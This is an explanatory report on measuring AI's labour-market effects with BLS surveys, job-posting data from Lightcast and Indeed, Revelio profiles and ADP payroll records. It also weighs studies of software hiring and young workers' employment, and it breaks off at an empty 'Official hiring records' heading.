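# Job postings and private workforce data as measures of AI's effect on US jobs

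## What official surveys and private sources each count

Most of what economists know about employment in the United States comes from surveys that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), an agency of the Department of Labor, has run for decades. To study the effects of artificial intelligence on jobs, researchers also use data from private companies: online job postings, career histories published on sites such as LinkedIn, and payroll records. They do so because BLS releases don't show whether employers currently want more AI skills or fewer junior programmers, while private data can show this within weeks, sometimes days. But postings, career histories and payroll records measure different things, so a count of one can fall in a month when a count of another rises.

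### The official sources

Five BLS programs matter here.

| Program | What it counts | When it appears | Occupations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Employment Statistics (CES), the "payroll survey" | Jobs on employers' payrolls in the pay period that includes the 12th | Monthly, about three weeks later | No |
| Current Population Survey (CPS), the "household survey" | People at work, and people looking for work | Monthly, in the same report | Yes, but thinly |
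| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Openings on the last business day of the month; hires and departures during it | Monthly, about a month later | No |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Jobs and wages in each occupation | Yearly, about six months later | Yes, in detail |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) | Nearly all jobs, from unemployment insurance records | Quarterly, five or six months later | No |

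The headline number of jobs gained or lost each month comes from CES. The survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with some 622,000 worksites, according to BLS economists Manning and Mance in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*. BLS draws a probability sample, meaning that every employer has a known chance of selection. It sorts employers by state, industry and size, picks at random within each group, and weights the answers. In an example from the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*, BLS surveys two of the 100 employers in a group, so each counts for 50.

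The first CES figure is provisional. BLS initially put job growth in July 2023 at 187,000. Late survey responses changed the figure to 157,000 and then 236,000, and two annual corrections lowered it to 184,000 and then 148,000 (Government Accountability Office, *Federal Statistics*, 2026). In these annual corrections, called benchmarking, BLS resets the survey estimate, which is based on employers with about 26% of US jobs, to match administrative records that cover about 97%. The QCEW is based on those records and is also the list from which BLS draws its samples.

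For the separate household survey, the Census Bureau tries to interview about 60,000 households a month on behalf of BLS, and the answers are used to calculate the unemployment rate. Unlike CES, the survey covers the self-employed and records age and occupation, but its sample is too small to follow a narrow occupation from month to month. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) illustrates this limit with computer programmers. About 69% of households respond, or some 41,000. If each has a little over one employed member, an occupation that employs one worker in a thousand would appear roughly fifty times in the sample, before any split by age.

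JOLTS comes closest to measuring demand for workers. BLS counts a job as open only if a specific position exists with work available, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside the establishment. BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports 7.3 million openings and 5.1 million hires in July 2026. The difference is not the number of jobs that went unfilled, because openings are counted on one day and hires over the whole month.

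Fewer people now answer these surveys. The CES response rate fell from 61% in April 2015 to 42.6% in March 2025, by the Richmond Fed's figures, and was 42.1% that September, the latest month in GAO's series. The household survey's rate fell from 87% to 69% in the ten years to September 2025. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) puts the JOLTS rate at only about 35%; since March 2026 BLS has posted JOLTS rates in its public database. CES figures of 60% or even 90% also circulate. The Stanford economist Brynjolfsson explains in *How representative is ADP employment data?* that these are collection rates, meaning the share of participating employers that have sent in their numbers by a given release.

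A low response rate biases an estimate only if nonrespondents differ from respondents, and BLS notes that response rates are a poor guide to that kind of bias. Studies of the household survey found little bias up to 2021. Bias in CES is harder for outsiders to judge because BLS has not released its own assessments, according to GAO. Nonresponse has clearly reduced the detail the surveys provide. BLS cut its target for the number of monthly CES estimates it publishes from 25,450 to 22,900 between fiscal years 2020 and 2025, and it now requires the household survey to detect a change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate, up from 0.2. This loss of detail affects questions about AI first, because they mostly concern small groups of workers.

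### Where AI falls through

Suppose employers suddenly stop looking for junior programmers. JOLTS will show fewer openings in the industries that employ them, but it doesn't break openings down by occupation, so it can't separate programmers from accountants, salespeople and managers in the same industries. OEWS does count programmers separately and reports their wages by industry. However, it is published once a year, and each release combines responses from several years, which smooths out sudden changes. It also doesn't report workers' ages. CES and the QCEW will show total employment in each industry, which may still be growing.

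Demand for skills is even harder to measure because none of these programs records what job advertisements ask for. The government's main description of what workers do is O*NET, a Department of Labor database that profiles more than 900 occupations. Researchers often use its task lists to score AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. O*NET was not designed to track change over time. According to Beech, the Department updates each profile infrequently, using 71 observations on average, and some of the data date back to 2006.

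A profile of the typical worker also misses changes in jobs that keep their old title. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*, a review from September 2026, describes a "journeyman electrician" at Base Power, a Texas company that installs home batteries. The electrician needs the usual license and must also understand systems in which power flows both ways between house and grid. OEWS would count this person as one more electrician, and O*NET does not fully describe the extra skills. The same problem arises with a programmer who now spends the day checking AI-written code.

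Other federal data fill some of the gaps. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but not how much or for what. It also has records that track individual workers from one employer to the next, but these lag by four to six months and omit occupations. Beech points out that nobody has linked the two datasets, even though the same agency holds both. In a review for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research and grantmaking organization, she concludes that federal sources cannot yet show conclusively whether or how AI is changing the labor market. The absence of a visible effect in official statistics is therefore weak evidence that no effect exists.

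To improve the data, a few states have begun adding job titles or occupation codes to the wage records that employers file. A group of senators has named the household survey and JOLTS among the places to collect better data on AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving federal survey data collection on AI's workforce impacts* drafts new questions for the household survey but proposes an alternative to revising JOLTS for tracking occupations.

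### How the private sources are made

Four companies supply most of the private data in this debate, and each company's business determines who is included in its data. Lightcast and Revelio Labs sell labor-market data. Indeed, which earns its money from employers who advertise jobs, and ADP, which processes payrolls, produce statistics as a by-product.

**Lightcast** sells its data to employers, colleges and governments. Its software collects advertisements from many job boards and company websites. Lightcast removes duplicates, since the same job often appears on several sites, and assigns each remaining posting an occupation code. It then searches the text for skills on its own list. This search makes it possible to count AI postings, and the count depends on which terms are on the list. Beech says the methods behind commercial postings data are typically proprietary, so outsiders cannot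 check them. The National Labor Exchange is a public alternative that is open to researchers. Its database contains postings from company websites and state job banks, and the state workforce agencies' association runs it with an employers' association.

**Indeed** publishes a daily index of the number of postings on its site, with February 1, 2020 set to 100. A reading of 80 means 20% fewer postings than on that day, just before the pandemic. Indeed seasonally adjusts the national, occupational-sector and regional series separately, using patterns from 2017 to 2019. The index does not show how many postings there are, and because its baseline is a single day, a sector that was hiring heavily in early 2020 will look weak for years afterwards.

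**Revelio Labs** starts from people. It gathers public profiles from professional networking sites and turns them into employment figures in several steps, which its 2025 methodology sets out in unusual detail for a private company:

1. A model removes fake accounts, using signs such as odd names or implausibly frequent job changes. Another procedure merges several profiles of the same person.
2. Revelio standardizes employers and job titles. "BofA" becomes Bank of America, and an "Apple Genius" joins the retail staff of other companies under a common occupation code. The software compares the text of each position with O*NET's descriptions and picks the closest match.
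3. It drops freelancers, the self-employed, interns and anyone at a company with fewer than five visible profiles. About 104 million profiles remain, equal to some 65% of the US workforce.
4. It corrects for delay. People are slow to update a profile, above all after a layoff, so a model looks at how much earlier months changed as late updates came in and predicts the changes still to come.
5. It weights the result. If only a quarter of nurses in Vermont have a profile, each one that Revelio sees counts as four.

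The totals used in the last step come from OEWS, so the private series depends on the official one that it is meant to be more timely than. Estimates for the most recent months, which are the ones people want private data for, also rely partly on a forecast. Revelio advertises that it covers two thirds of workers, against 27% for the payroll survey, but a larger sample is not necessarily more representative. Its profiles are a convenience sample of people who chose to post one, disproportionately white-collar workers in cities and at large firms. The weights can correct only for differences that Revelio can observe.

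**ADP** runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers at over 500,000 employers, about one private-sector worker in five. Its records show who is on a company's books and who was paid each week. The two counts diverged in the pandemic, when many people stayed on payrolls without pay. ADP's monthly National Employment Report relies mainly on the count of people on the books. ADP reweights its clients by industry, state and size to match the QCEW, and lowers their growth rates because firms that outsource payroll tend to grow faster than others. This description comes from Brynjolfsson, who helps produce the report. ADP's clients are also a convenience sample, but payroll entries, unlike profiles, don't depend on anyone remembering to update them. The payroll records don't cover job postings.

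### Postings, hires and employment

A job posting is an advertisement, while JOLTS counts vacancies. Even after Revelio merges duplicates, its count of active postings is well above the JOLTS count of openings, mostly because their definitions differ. Revelio includes any posting that was online at any time in the month, while JOLTS counts openings on one day. Unlike JOLTS, Revelio doesn't require that work be able to start within 30 days, and it treats a posting without a removal date as still active. One posting may also represent several vacancies or none. In a 2024 analysis that Beech cites, between 18% and 22% of online listings were "ghost jobs", which the employer never meant to fill.

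Job postings also differ from hires, and employment depends on departures as well as hires. A company with 1,000 programmers might post 60 jobs in March, hire 40 people and lose 30, ending the month with 1,010. In April it posts 45 jobs, hires 35 people and loses 20, ending with 1,025. Postings fell by a quarter and hires by an eighth, but employment grew by more than in March because fewer people left and needed replacing. Economists would be right to report falling demand for programmers from the postings data and rising employment from the payroll data.

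By Revelio's estimates, active US job postings fell 2.4% from September to October 2026, while employment rose by 26,000. The measures can also respond to AI at different times. If a company decides it no longer needs junior programmers but lays nobody off, its entry-level postings stop at once, its hiring stops a little later, and its count of young programmers shrinks only as those already there leave or grow older.

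The main attraction of postings is that they move early, and Brookings cites nuclear technicians as an example. In August 2025, BLS projected that their number would fall by 8% between 2024 and 2034. Revelio's data showed that postings for them were about 68% higher in 2025 than in 2024, and in its next update BLS projected 1% growth from 2025 to 2035. Brookings concludes that the postings gave an earlier and likely more accurate signal. The signal was earlier, but whether it was more accurate is unknown, because the comparison is between one year of postings and two forecasts for the mid-2030s, and employment in those years has not yet been measured. Postings could also rise by 68% with only a very small rise in employment, if the occupation is small or if employers keep advertising jobs they struggle to fill.

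## Counting demand for AI skills in job postings

Lightcast and Indeed look for different terms when they count AI postings, and their figures for the AI share of US postings differ by more than one percentage point.

### Two lists, two percentages

Lightcast classifies a job posting as an AI posting if it mentions at least one of more than 300 AI skills. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the results every spring in its AI Index report. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes the series, describes the definition as broad, covering AI ethics and governance as well as technical skills. Lightcast updates the list each year. According to its *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest update added 24 skills and a new cluster for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions and coordinate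 tasks instead of only answering questions.

Indeed's AI Tracker gives the share of job postings on the site that contain at least one AI-related keyword, averaged over seven days. Some of the keywords concern AI in general ("machine learning", "data science", "artificial intelligence") and others concern generative AI, which produces text, images or code ("large language models"). Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's research arm, used a list of 591 keywords for a 2025 analysis.

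| Period | Lightcast, share of US postings | Indeed, share of US postings |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 1.5% (implied) | 3.3% at the year's peak |
| 2024 | about 1.6% (implied) | |
| 2025 | 2.5% | under 3% at midyear, 4.2% in December |
| April 2026 | | 5.4% |
| June 2026 | | 5.9% |

Lightcast's 2.5% figure comes from its *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026), which reports an increase of 55% in a year and 72% since 2022. The same page lists 2.6% for the US in a comparison of countries and doesn't explain the difference. Indeed's April figure comes from Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026), and its latest figure, for June, comes from a monthly Hiring Lab update (2026).

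Timing explains much of the gap for 2025. Lightcast's figure covers the whole year, while Indeed's 4.2% is for the last week, and the share was climbing during the year. A chart in Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines*, an account of a 2025 talk by its chief economist, Svenja Gudell, ends in June with the share still below 3%. Indeed's average for the year was probably around 3%.

The lists of search terms explain part of the remaining difference. Nearly 74% of the AI postings in Indeed's 2025 analysis used the bare term "AI", and only 2% named ChatGPT. Lightcast looks for skills, so it is less likely to count a posting just because the company describes itself as AI-driven, although its list also includes "artificial intelligence". The postings they count also differ. Indeed counts those on its own site on a given day, so a posting that stays up for three months is counted every day. Lightcast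 counts postings from many sites over the whole year.

Even Indeed's own figures depend on the keywords chosen. Searches for AI roles made up less than 1% of all job searches on Indeed in early 2026, when the tracker stood near 5%, but the tracker uses a broader pool of keywords, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job seeker searches for AI roles have grown* (2026).

### What a yearly revision does to a trend

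A 55% rise to 2.5% implies a share of about 1.6% in 2024, based on the new skills list in the 2026 edition of the AI Index. The 2025 edition's figure for 2024 may differ, even for the same postings, because it excludes the 24 skills added to the list. Lightcast doesn't say whether it recounts all earlier years whenever it revises the list. It evidently recounted at least 2024 this time, because it reports that agentic AI skills rose from 0.06% of postings in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025, and the earlier edition had no agentic AI cluster.

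If no posting that mentions agentic AI mentioned any other AI skill, the share without the new cluster would have risen from 1.55% to 2.27%, an increase of 46% instead of 55%. The cluster's real effect should be smaller, because most of these postings probably do mention another skill on the list. But on the same assumption, comparing a 2024 share from a list without the cluster with a 2025 share from a list that includes it would show a rise of 61%.

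Recounting old postings with the new list removes that artificial jump, but the count still favors recent years. Lightcast adds terms once employers have started using them, so a list drawn up in 2026 fits the language of 2025 better than that of 2015. The nearly 300% growth that Lightcast reports for the past decade partly reflects this. A list that never changed would instead undercount recent demand. Mentions of ChatGPT and chatbots fell between 2024 and 2025 while mentions of AI agents soared, and a list fixed in 2023 would have captured only the fall.

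### Share and count

The denominator would cause a separate problem even if the list were perfect. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, AI postings at the end of 2025 were 134% above their February 2020 level, while all postings were 6% above theirs. AI's share of postings had therefore grown by a factor of 2.34 / 1.06, or about 2.2. Since the share was 4.2% at the end of 2025, it must have been about 1.9% in February 2020.

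If postings in February 2020 are scaled to 10,000, 190 of them mentioned AI. On the same scale, there were 10,600 postings in December 2025, and 445 mentioned AI. In the hiring boom of early 2022, Indeed's index reached roughly 160, or 16,000 postings on this scale. At that period's peak share of 3.3%, about 530 of them mentioned AI. So at the end of 2025 the share of postings mentioning AI was at a record, but their number was about a sixth below its peak. If the same 445 AI postings had been among the 16,000 of early 2022, their share would have been 2.8% instead of 4.2%. The difference is due entirely to there being fewer other postings.

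This effect has been less important lately. Total postings fell by 5.2% during 2025, which alone would have raised a 3% share to less than 3.2%. By June 2026, the share was 5.9% and the index was 101. The number of AI postings had also passed its 2022 peak, reaching nearly 600 on the same scale.

In tech, the share of postings that mention AI still depends heavily on the total number of postings. At the end of 2025, Indeed's tech postings were 34% below their early 2020 level, while those mentioning AI were 45% above it. The share mentioning AI had more than doubled, but it would have risen by half even if the number of AI postings had stayed the same. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing...* that over 47% of software development postings mentioned AI in April 2026, but that share may also partly reflect a fall in total postings.

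### What employers mean when they mention AI

Lightcast, which sells job-posting data, argues that when new AI skills appear in postings, organizations have moved beyond experiments and are making real investments. Indeed's 2025 analysis gives some reason to doubt this.

Indeed Hiring Lab took several hundred thousand postings from July 2024 to June 2025, pulled out the words around each AI mention, and used software to group similar passages. The researchers merged the resulting 27 themes into five categories and put each posting in the category it fitted best. About 52% of AI postings concerned building AI or using it directly, 13.6% mentioned AI only as a recruiting tool, and roughly a quarter had no clear theme. The rest were about computer systems, AI-powered customer services and, in 1% of cases, software that matches truck drivers with loads.

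Food preparation is the clearest case of a misleading keyword, because 95% of its AI mentions concerned recruiting. A restaurant might send applicants to an AI-driven hiring platform or text-messaging service, for example, but the cook needs no AI skills. The figure for nurses and medical technicians was around 70%, though this may be too high because Indeed says its recruiting category includes some passages about patient care. Among driving jobs, 47% of AI postings were about load matching. These drivers use the output of an AI system, but their employers aren't asking for any knowledge of AI.

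The quarter without a theme includes employers who invite applicants to join "the next great AI growth story". Some of these firms may have plans that they left out of the advertisement. Others may not have plans yet. Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed, says in Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) that many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI".

Even the 52% is a generous measure of demand for AI skills. It includes marketers who write prompts as well as engineers who develop models, and its underlying themes include cloud and data services. Applying it to a tracker reading of just under 3%, about the level when the study period ended, gives roughly 1.5% of all postings in which AI is part of the work. The 52% could be too high or too low for the June 2026 reading of 5.9%, because the mix of postings may have changed.

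Laws can also change the share of postings that mention AI. Wilson reported in *Ontario* (2026) that this share tripled in the province. Ontario's Working for Workers Four Act requires larger employers to state in a posting whether they use AI to screen applicants, and a keyword search can count that notice as an AI mention even if the job doesn't involve AI.

Another difficulty is that a few companies write most of these postings. According to Gudell, 1% of companies account for 90% of AI postings on Indeed, and 95% of employers have none. If a few large recruiters add a sentence about AI to their standard text, the national share of postings that mention AI rises, possibly across dozens of occupations at once.

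The 95% is also not the share of firms that don't use AI. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Dallas Fed article (Smith 2026), cites a May 2026 survey in which two thirds of Texas firms said they used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. A firm can give its accountants a chatbot without mentioning AI in a job posting, and a firm that isn't hiring has no postings.

Some economists nevertheless use AI postings to measure adoption, but they make a narrower claim. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, treats Lightcast's generative AI labels as a sign of a firm's official practice and accepts that they miss what employees do informally. As a check, he compares postings with executives' earnings calls and finds that the same industries mention generative AI most in both. This is useful evidence that the labels aren't noise, but weaker evidence against self-promotion,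 because companies also want to look modern on earnings calls.

A job posting that mentions AI may reflect a required skill, a tool the company uses, or an image it wants to project, and the keyword alone doesn't show which. The total number of these postings is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs require AI skills. It is most useful for tracking change within one occupation and one provider's keyword list, where the mix of meanings is likely to be steadier.

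### Scoring tasks instead of matching words

Another approach is to estimate how much of the work described in a posting AI could do, whether or not the posting mentions AI. This measures exposure to AI rather than demand for AI skills. An advertisement for a technical writer, for example, may never mention AI but still describe work that a language model can largely do.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, applied this approach to Lightcast postings from January 2021 to June 2025. The full set of more than 188 million postings was too large to process, so the researchers grouped the postings by occupation, industry and seniority and randomly sampled 5% of each group in each half-year, for a total of 9.4 million.

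One language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, read each posting and extracted between three and ten tasks. A second, GPT-5-nano, then judged whether generative AI could cut the time for each task by at least half without loss of quality. A task counts fully if an off-the-shelf tool could do this, half if it would take additional software built around the tool, and otherwise not at all. Tasks tied to specialized skills get twice the weight of general ones. In one of the paper's examples, a technical consultant posting has eight tasks with a total weight of 15. Tasks that make up 11 of the 15 count fully and those that make up the other 4 count half, so the posting's score is (11 + 2) / 15, or 0.87. The average across all postings is 0.40.

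That average can fall because employers advertise different jobs or because they describe the same jobs differently. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues treat each combination of occupation, industry and seniority as a job type. Average exposure is every type's share of postings multiplied by its score, all added up. The change since 2021 then has three parts, each summed over all job types:

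- change in share × old score (hiring for different jobs)
- old share × change in score (rewritten tasks)
- change in share × change in score (both together)

Imagine a labor market with only developers and electricians.

| | Old share | Old score | New share | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40% | 0.7 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Electricians | 60% | 0.2 | 70% | 0.2 |

Average exposure drops by 0.08, from 0.40 to 0.32. The shift in hiring from developers to electricians contributes −0.05 (−0.07 for developers and +0.02 for electricians). Changes to the tasks in developer postings contribute −0.04 (0.4 × −0.1). The remaining +0.01 (−0.1 × −0.1) arises because the developers' lower score now applies to fewer postings.

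A fixed score for each occupation would capture only the −0.05. If developers always score 0.7, their change in score is zero, and so are the other two parts. O*NET's infrequent updates don't solve this. A fixed score also treats junior and senior developers as equally exposed, although senior jobs in these postings average 0.58 and junior ones 0.43.

From the third quarter of 2023 on, the researchers attribute 52% of the movement in exposure to hiring for different jobs, 39.5% to rewritten tasks and 8.5% to both together. They describe these as shares of the decline, but the calculation ignores plus and minus signs. In the example above, the same method would give 50%, 40% and 10%, counting the last part as a contribution even though it made the decline smaller.

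The decline itself is modest. Compared with 2021, average exposure was 0.018 lower in the third quarter of 2023, only 0.006 lower a year later, and 0.020 lower in the second quarter of 2025. That is about 5% of its level at most, with a partial recovery in the middle. The split also varies with seniority:

| | Different jobs | Rewritten tasks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
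| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

"Intermediate" here means any posting without clear wording about seniority. These postings make up 87% of the sample, so the overall result largely reflects postings of unknown seniority. The large share for rewritten tasks comes from this group.

The decomposition also doesn't identify a cause. Higher interest rates could have reduced hiring in finance and information, two highly exposed sectors. When the researchers repeated the decomposition within sectors, rewritten tasks contributed almost as much as before, and hiring for different jobs contributed somewhat less. A simple shift between sectors is therefore unlikely to explain the rewriting, but this doesn't show that employers rewrote the tasks because of AI.

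The language models may also be unreliable. The first may miss tasks or invent them, and it has to find at least three even in an advertisement that describes one. The second estimates what AI can do without testing it. But because the same model is applied to every year, a falling score can't simply reflect a change in the standard. Random mistakes should also largely cancel out over millions of postings.

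Mistakes that change over time would not cancel out. GPT-5-nano had instructions to treat tasks with substantial in-person interaction as unexposed. If employers began to stress on-site teamwork after calling staff back to the office, scores could fall even if the work stayed much the same. Longer advertisements, or ones written with AI's help, could also change which tasks the first model picks out. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human readers. They find that their scores, averaged by occupation, agree closely with an established occupational measure, but that measure has one fixed score per occupation, so it can't confirm a change over time. The total decline is 0.02, so even a slight drift in how employers write could account for much of the apparent change in work.

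## Whether the fall in software and entry-level hiring shows an effect of AI

Indeed's index of job postings for software developers (February 2020 = 100) peaked at 233.8 in early 2022, then fell by almost three quarters to a low of 61.1 on May 17, 2025. By mid-November 2026 it had risen to 81.6, according to Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026*, the source for all these readings. Boot.dev sells programming courses and says a strong job market is good for its business, but its numbers are consistent with Indeed's own figures, which were 72 on May 1 and about 73 in June.

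### One index, several headlines

| Starting point | Index then | Mid-November 2026 (81.6) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2020 | 100 | 18% lower |
| Peak in early 2022 | 233.8 | 65% lower |
| February 24, 2025 | about 63 | about 29% higher |
| Low of May 17, 2025 | 61.1 | about a third higher |

In mid-2026 Indeed Hiring Lab reported that software postings had grown by almost 15% since February 24, 2025, while all postings had fallen by 7%. It chose that date because it was around when Anthropic launched Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. In the same day's data, software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level. Both figures are correct, but the 15% growth is measured from close to the bottom of the slump, and software postings kept falling for almost three months after the launch.

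The choice of starting date can reverse the apparent effect of AI. The occupations most exposed to AI generally lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but generally gained the most between May 2025 and May 2026. Hiring Lab suggests that AI may be shifting from destroying jobs to creating them, but warns that correlation isn't causation. A simpler possibility is that postings had the most room to recover in the occupations where they had fallen most.

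Senior roles accounted for 71% of the rise in software postings from May 2025 to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, with some overlap between the two groups. Hiring Lab reads this as demand for experienced people who can work with AI. However, it doesn't give the senior share of software postings in May 2025. If that share was already around 70%, senior and other roles grew at about the same rate.

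Hiring has been weaker than job advertising. In December 2025, LinkedIn's hiring rate was 7% below its 2016 average for software engineers and 22% below for entry-level engineers, according to figures reproduced by Boot.dev. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) reports that engineering openings at tech companies have risen by 44% since January 2024, while hires of engineers have fallen by 17%. He concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. But he counts openings worldwide and hires only in the US, so companies may also be recruiting more abroad. The official count of software developers, in OEWS, is too slow to settle this.

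The boom and bust in software postings does not by itself point to AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) shows that software was the only field it examined that had more than doubled its postings in 2022, though banking came close. By February 2025, software listings were about 35% below their level of five years earlier. Hospitality and tourism listings were down 18%, and AI is unlikely to have caused that drop. CIO Dive reports that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributes the tech slump partly to overstaffing after the pandemic.

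### What an effect of AI should look like

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A later fall in postings for AI-exposed occupations might be an effect of AI, or it might continue an earlier decline. An event study distinguishes the two by comparing exposed and less exposed occupations in every quarter before and after the release.

Three economists at the New York Fed did this with Lightcast postings from 2018 to 2025 in Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026). They describe their method in words. As an equation, it looks like this:

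ln Pₒₜ = αₒ + γₜ + Σₖ βₖ (Hₒ × Dₖₜ) + εₒₜ

- Pₒₜ is the number of postings for occupation o in quarter t, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- αₒ is a constant for each occupation, since some always have more postings than others.
- γₜ is a constant for each quarter. It absorbs ups and downs common to all occupations.
- Hₒ is 1 if the occupation's AI exposure is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise 0.
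- Dₖₜ is 1 if quarter t is quarter k, and otherwise 0. The sum runs over every quarter except the third of 2022, the last before ChatGPT.
- βₖ is the gap between exposed and other occupations in quarter k, compared with the gap in that omitted quarter.
- εₒₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose postings for an exposed occupation fall from 1,000 in the third quarter of 2022 to 700 a year later, while postings for a less exposed one fall from 1,000 to 900. Then β for the later quarter is ln 0.7 − ln 0.9, or about −0.25. That corresponds to 22% fewer postings (0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78) than the exposed occupation would have had if its postings had also fallen by 10%.

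If AI reduced demand, β should be close to zero in every quarter before ChatGPT and then turn negative, probably more so as AI spreads. But the New York Fed economists found that demand in exposed occupations began to fall relative to less exposed ones before 2022, with no clear additional break in the trend after ChatGPT, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. They conclude that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but isn't its main cause.

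AI could have reduced postings for exposed occupations later, even though the decline began before late 2022. Without AI, postings might have recovered in 2024, so flat postings that year could still reflect a loss. A sudden fall in late 2022 wouldn't have proved that AI was responsible either, because γₜ removes only shocks that affect all occupations alike. β would still include the effect of a slump specific to tech and finance.

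The economists ran a second event study within the exposed occupations, comparing junior with senior postings. The difference fluctuated without a trend, whereas an effect concentrated on beginners would have reduced junior postings relative to senior ones. This comparison depends on Lightcast correctly inferring seniority from a posting's text. Most postings in Wang and colleagues' Lightcast sample didn't clearly indicate seniority, so the junior and senior groups may be a small part of the market.

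### Young workers in payroll data

Payroll data show a much sharper pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, revised August 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of ADP clients. It sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among older workers. There was also no sign of economy-wide displacement, as total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth.

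The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. A graduate who takes a less exposed job instead of one in programming lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the other, and both changes widen the gap. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. The gap has grown, but more slowly than the headline figures in successive versions of the paper suggest. The earlier figures, 13% and 16%, came from regressions that adjust for changes at each firm. On the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

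Some details do point toward AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used usage records from Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group of occupations but not consistently in the second. The link between automation and falling employment was weaker among older workers. The gap also remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, so programmers alone don't explain it.

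The researchers call their results descriptive and concede several weaknesses:

- **Education.** The most exposed fifth of occupations declined by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates halves this to 9 points. In a second sample, of firms present since 2021, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Hardly any jobs allow a clean comparison, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.
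- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed in the first months of the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only undid the boom, leaving about 17 that need another explanation.
- **National data.** In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households, the gap was only 2 points in 2024 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparable ADP figure was 13. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but not on education, health and public administration. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference.

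The education control is the hardest to interpret. If the pandemic disrupted college students' training, the control removes a distortion, and 9 points is the better estimate. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is the better estimate.

### Interest rates and aging out

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that a slump in hiring before ChatGPT could have produced the payroll pattern without AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. In Lightcast data, they find that postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve started to raise interest rates. That peak is compatible with the New York Fed's earlier date, since an occupation's postings can still be rising, but more slowly than those for other occupations.

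The argument about timing is strong. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the employment decline had occurred by June 2023. If AI caused that early decline, companies had about six months to judge an unreliable new technology, build it into their systems and reduce their junior staff. OpenAI didn't launch a version of ChatGPT for large companies until August 2023.

Iscenko and Curto Millet explain why a hiring freeze would affect young workers most by imagining an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because workers aging into it replace those aging out. A general hiring freeze therefore looks like a problem specific to beginners.

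The interest-rate part of the argument is weaker. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, which they consider especially sensitive to rates. Less than 2% of workers in the least exposed occupations are in these sectors. They also cite a 2020 paper by Zens and colleagues, who found that rate changes affected workers with easily automated tasks more. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Using data from Zens and colleagues' paper, they find that occupations more exposed to generative AI are less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI.

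These data aren't ideal for the purpose. They cover broad groups of occupations and don't distinguish workers by age. They also cover only interest rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries, so they may not show how the 2022 increases affected software companies.

In their reply, the Stanford researchers concede that causes other than AI explain at least part of the decline before 2024. After adjusting for each firm's overall changes in employment, they found a significant decline only from 2024 on. A 2024 start would fit AI adoption much better than an earlier one. But *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that these firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices since the researchers improved their data processing, so the 2024 date is less certain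 than it seemed in February.

### Official hiring records

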